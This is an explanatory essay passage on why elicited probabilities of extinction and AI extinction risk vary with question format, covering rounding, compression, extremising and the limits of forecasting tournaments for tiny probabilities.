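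Rounding to the nearest 5 can turn a belief of 3% into 5%, but it turns 1 in 15 million into zero. People who round this way but avoid zero, perhaps because it would mean that extinction is impossible, can answer no lower than 5%. This may partly explain the graduates' median, but without each person's answers to other questions it is only a guess.

Rounding can also make a median look more precise than it is, as a reader of the institute's announcement noted about the tournament. Suppose 30% of people answer below 5%, 40% answer exactly 5%, and 30% answer above it. Nearly every large sample from this population will have a median of exactly 5%, so the confidence interval will be very narrow. The narrow interval results from how consistently people choose a round number and is little evidence of how precisely they know the risk.

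### Small chances pulled towards the middle

The third habit is compression, or overstating small chances and understating large ones. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues had people estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. People overestimated rare causes, such as botulism, and underestimated common ones, such as heart disease. Participants also gave lower estimates after learning the death toll from electrocution than after learning the much higher toll from car accidents.

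Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, connect such errors to people's doubts about their own answers. They asked people how sure they were of each answer, and those who were less sure gave answers closer to the middle. A simple version of the idea is

stated chance = weight × belief + (1 − weight) × 50%.

Very slight compression would produce the graduates' answer. If they believe the chance is 1 in 15 million and the weight is 0.9, the stated chance is almost exactly 5%. For AI, a weight of 0.96 turns 1 in 30 million into 2%. Compression could therefore explain the whole gap between the two formats, if the graduates really believed the smaller numbers.

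The same formula is almost useless for correcting a stated chance. If the stated chance is 5%, a weight of 0.91 gives a belief of 0.55%, a weight of 0.90 gives zero, and a weight of 0.89 gives a negative number. An analyst would have to know the weight very precisely to tell a belief of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 15 million.

### How extremising works

Forecasting researchers usually correct for compression on a different scale. Extremising takes a forecast, normally the average of a group, and pushes it away from 50% by raising its odds to a power:

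new odds = (chance / (1 − chance))^power.

Raising the odds to a power of 1 changes nothing. A forecast of 5% has odds of 1 to 19, and a power of 2 makes them 1 to 361, which is a chance of about 0.28%. The same power moves a forecast of 95% to 99.72% and leaves 50% unchanged.

Extremising makes sense even when nobody hedges. Suppose two people start from even chances, see separate pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 70%, so their average is also 70%. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, and arrive at 84%. Raising the average's odds to the power of 2 gives the same answer. If both people had seen the same evidence, 70% would already be right, and extremising would make the forecast overconfident. The best power therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, as well as on their habits.

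Raising the odds to an ordinary power does not reconcile the graduates' two answers. Turning 5% into 1 in 15 million takes a power of about 5.6, which would also turn a 30% forecast into less than 1%. In the tournament, it would change the experts' 6% to about 1 in 5 million and the superforecasters' 1% to about 1 in 150 billion. The two groups' estimates would then differ by a factor of about 30,000 instead of 6.

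The AI answers don't fit this power either, because getting from 2% to 1 in 30 million requires a power of about 4.4. The medians look more as if the graduates had divided their answers by similar numbers, 750,000 for extinction in general and 600,000 for AI. This would be expected if the new examples and format had moved people to another part of the scale, where they kept roughly the same ratio between the two risks. But two medians are weak evidence for any such pattern.

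Another correction adjusts forecasts to obey the rules of probability, such as the rule that extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. This doesn't help to choose between the formats, because the medians in both formats already obey that rule.

### Where extremising has worked

Extremising has a good record on questions whose answers become known. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) cites a study by Mandel and Barnes, who found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident. Making the forecasts more extreme removed much of the bias. Studies of forecasting tournaments have also typically found that extremising improves the accuracy of a group's combined forecast.

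It helps only if the forecasts are too moderate to begin with. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, summarised in EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), analysed about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. If events forecast at 20% do happen 20% of the time, a power of 2 would change the forecast to 6% and raise its expected Brier score, the penalty from the previous section, from 0.16 to 0.18.

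### Why this record doesn't settle extinction risk

Researchers choose the power by looking at how past questions turned out. For extinction, the only past outcome is our survival so far, which is compatible with both of the graduates' answers. Borrowing a power from elections or wars assumes that people compress the chance of extinction by the same amount, which the experiment gives good reason to doubt.

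Extremising away from 50% also assumes that 50% is a sensible starting point, which is reasonable for a close election. But if several people start from a chance of 1 in a million and separate evidence raises each person's estimate to 5%, combining their evidence should raise the estimate above 5%, while extremising would lower it.

Very small chances are also hard to check, even when outcomes are available. A hundred questions are enough to tell forecasts of 5% from forecasts of 0.28%, because the first should produce about five events and the second probably none. A researcher would need several hundred thousand questions to tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 15 million.

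Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, go further and argue that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with the methods used to assess extreme risks, partly because a small error in a tiny probability can mean a very large error in the size of the disaster to prepare for. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who work on such tournaments, accept part of this in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They call the tournaments misaligned with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, where feedback on accuracy is slow.

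The 2022 tournament included short-run questions partly to see whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust. These questions haven't helped much with that, because the institute found no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about existential risk (*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*). Simple rules also did well on the short-run questions, partly because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

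For the long-run questions, the tournament rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had tested this method on questions with checkable outcomes, where it produced forecasts as accurate as those from people rewarded directly for accuracy. The method can't remove a habit that everyone shares, though, because if a whole group inflates small chances to 5%, the person who predicts 5% gets the reward.

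Some long-range forecasts can eventually be checked. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Forecasts of this kind cover many countries, so some of the events happen and others don't, which allows a comparison that isn't possible for human extinction.

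A more promising approach is to test the formats on small risks that are already known. Karger suggests asking for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting, which can be checked against official statistics. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind in 2024. The first few hundred participants gave more accurate answers in some formats than in others, though Karger didn't yet know whether the result would hold up. Even if one format were clearly more accurate, it might not be more accurate for extinction risk, because people can draw on experience when they think about stings.

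Automated forecasters may make such tests cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds. Unlike the graduates, an automated forecaster can answer in both formats with no memory of its first answer. If its answers also differed by a factor of hundreds of thousands, its record on traditional questions would be no reason to trust either one.
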